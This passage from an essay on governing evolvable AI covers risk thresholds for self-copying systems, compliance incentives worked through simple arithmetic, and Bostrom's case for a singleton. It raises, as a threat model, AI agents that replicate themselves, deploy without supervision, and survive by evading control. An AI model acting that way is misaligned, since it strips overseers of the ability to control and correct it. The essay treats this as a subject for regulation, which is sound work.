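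Regulators would also need to know which systems to control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking for five properties:

1. The system can create copies or new instances by itself.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and can be inherited.
3. It has some source of variation, such as rewriting its own instructions.
4. Rewards, market success or the ability to evade control affect which variants survive.
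5. It has access to an outside environment, for example through a browser or cloud computing.

The first four correspond closely to Lewontin's conditions. Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact systems to keep records of each system's ancestry, including its prompts and memories. These records would help researchers find out whether selection is happening, which the Hugging Face data can't show. Rana and Singh would also forbid systems from obtaining cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision.

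### Whether firms and states would comply

Each company may gain by breaking a rule that benefits them all. Suppose a rule forbids ten companies from letting their agents copy themselves freely. A company that breaks it gains 10 but adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost every company 100. The added risk costs that company 2 on average, so it is better off breaking the rule whatever the others do. But if all ten break it, each gains 10 and loses 20 on average.

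A fine of 40 would remove the incentive to break the rule if regulators caught more than 20% of violations. If each firm expected to lose 600 in the disaster, breaking the rule would add 12 to its own expected loss, and it would obey without any fine. The firms most likely to break the rule are therefore those that think the danger is exaggerated. Firms that obeyed out of self-interest would still be ignoring any harm to the public.

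Governments are harder to fine. *Morality as Cooperation Part III* compares the United Nations to a failed state because it has no army and can't enforce treaties or international law. The essay also argues that full disarmament is unstable because one country's military build-up forces others to respond. A treaty on copying AI systems would face the same problem if a state could gain a military advantage by secretly breaking it. States deal with each other repeatedly, so they could respond to a violation by withdrawing from the agreement, but only if they detected it. Large data centres are difficult to hide, but outsiders would find it much harder to see what the programs in them are allowed to do.

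### Ending or limiting competition

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argued that evolution does not reliably lead to better forms of life. He thought competition could gradually eliminate every kind of being that people care about while still producing complex and intelligent organizations. His examples were uploads that outsource all their mental work and agents that do nothing but work. If evolution took this direction, he thought the only remedy might be a globally coordinated policy to change which agents multiply fastest.

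A tax could offset the advantage of agents that reinvest everything, but it would need to be global. Suppose that some agents spend 1% of their capital on music and friendship in each period, while their rivals reinvest everything. Taxing the rivals' capital at 1% each period would remove their advantage, provided that nobody reinvested the revenue. If rivals who escaped the tax started with 1% of all capital, they would own half of it after about 457 periods.

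A singleton could prevent such an escape. Bostrom used the word for many arrangements, including a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a very powerful AI system and a shared moral code with some means of enforcement. A singleton could contain many cultures and allow plenty of competition, as long as no group could overturn the rules that held it together.

The wrong people, or an AI system with the wrong goals, could gain control of a singleton. *Morality as Cooperation Part III* treats authoritarian government as an alignment problem, in which a state stops serving its citizens and has grown too strong for them to take it back. The citizens of a worldwide tyranny would also have no foreign country to flee to or ask for help. Even a small risk adds up if nobody can reverse the result. If a singleton had a 0.1% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny each year, it would have a 63%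 chance of becoming one within 1,000 years.

A world authority with fewer powers would be less dangerous. It might control only violence and the copying of AI systems and leave everything else to local governments, much as the United States stops Texas from invading New Mexico without running the towns in either state. Elections and independent courts could limit it further, although the essay describes such protections as delicate and open to attack. But to find and stop every unauthorized copy in the world, it would need extensive powers of surveillance and force, and whoever captured the authority could use those powers for other purposes.

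Whether this risk is worth taking depends partly on how much growth an agent gives up for the things people value. If the loss were as small as Shulman's estimate for interstellar probes, these things could survive a very long competition without a singleton. If the loss were 1% a period, they would need protection much sooner. A singleton formed to protect them would also have to choose which values to protect, and a mistake in that choice could outlast the competition the singleton was meant to control.
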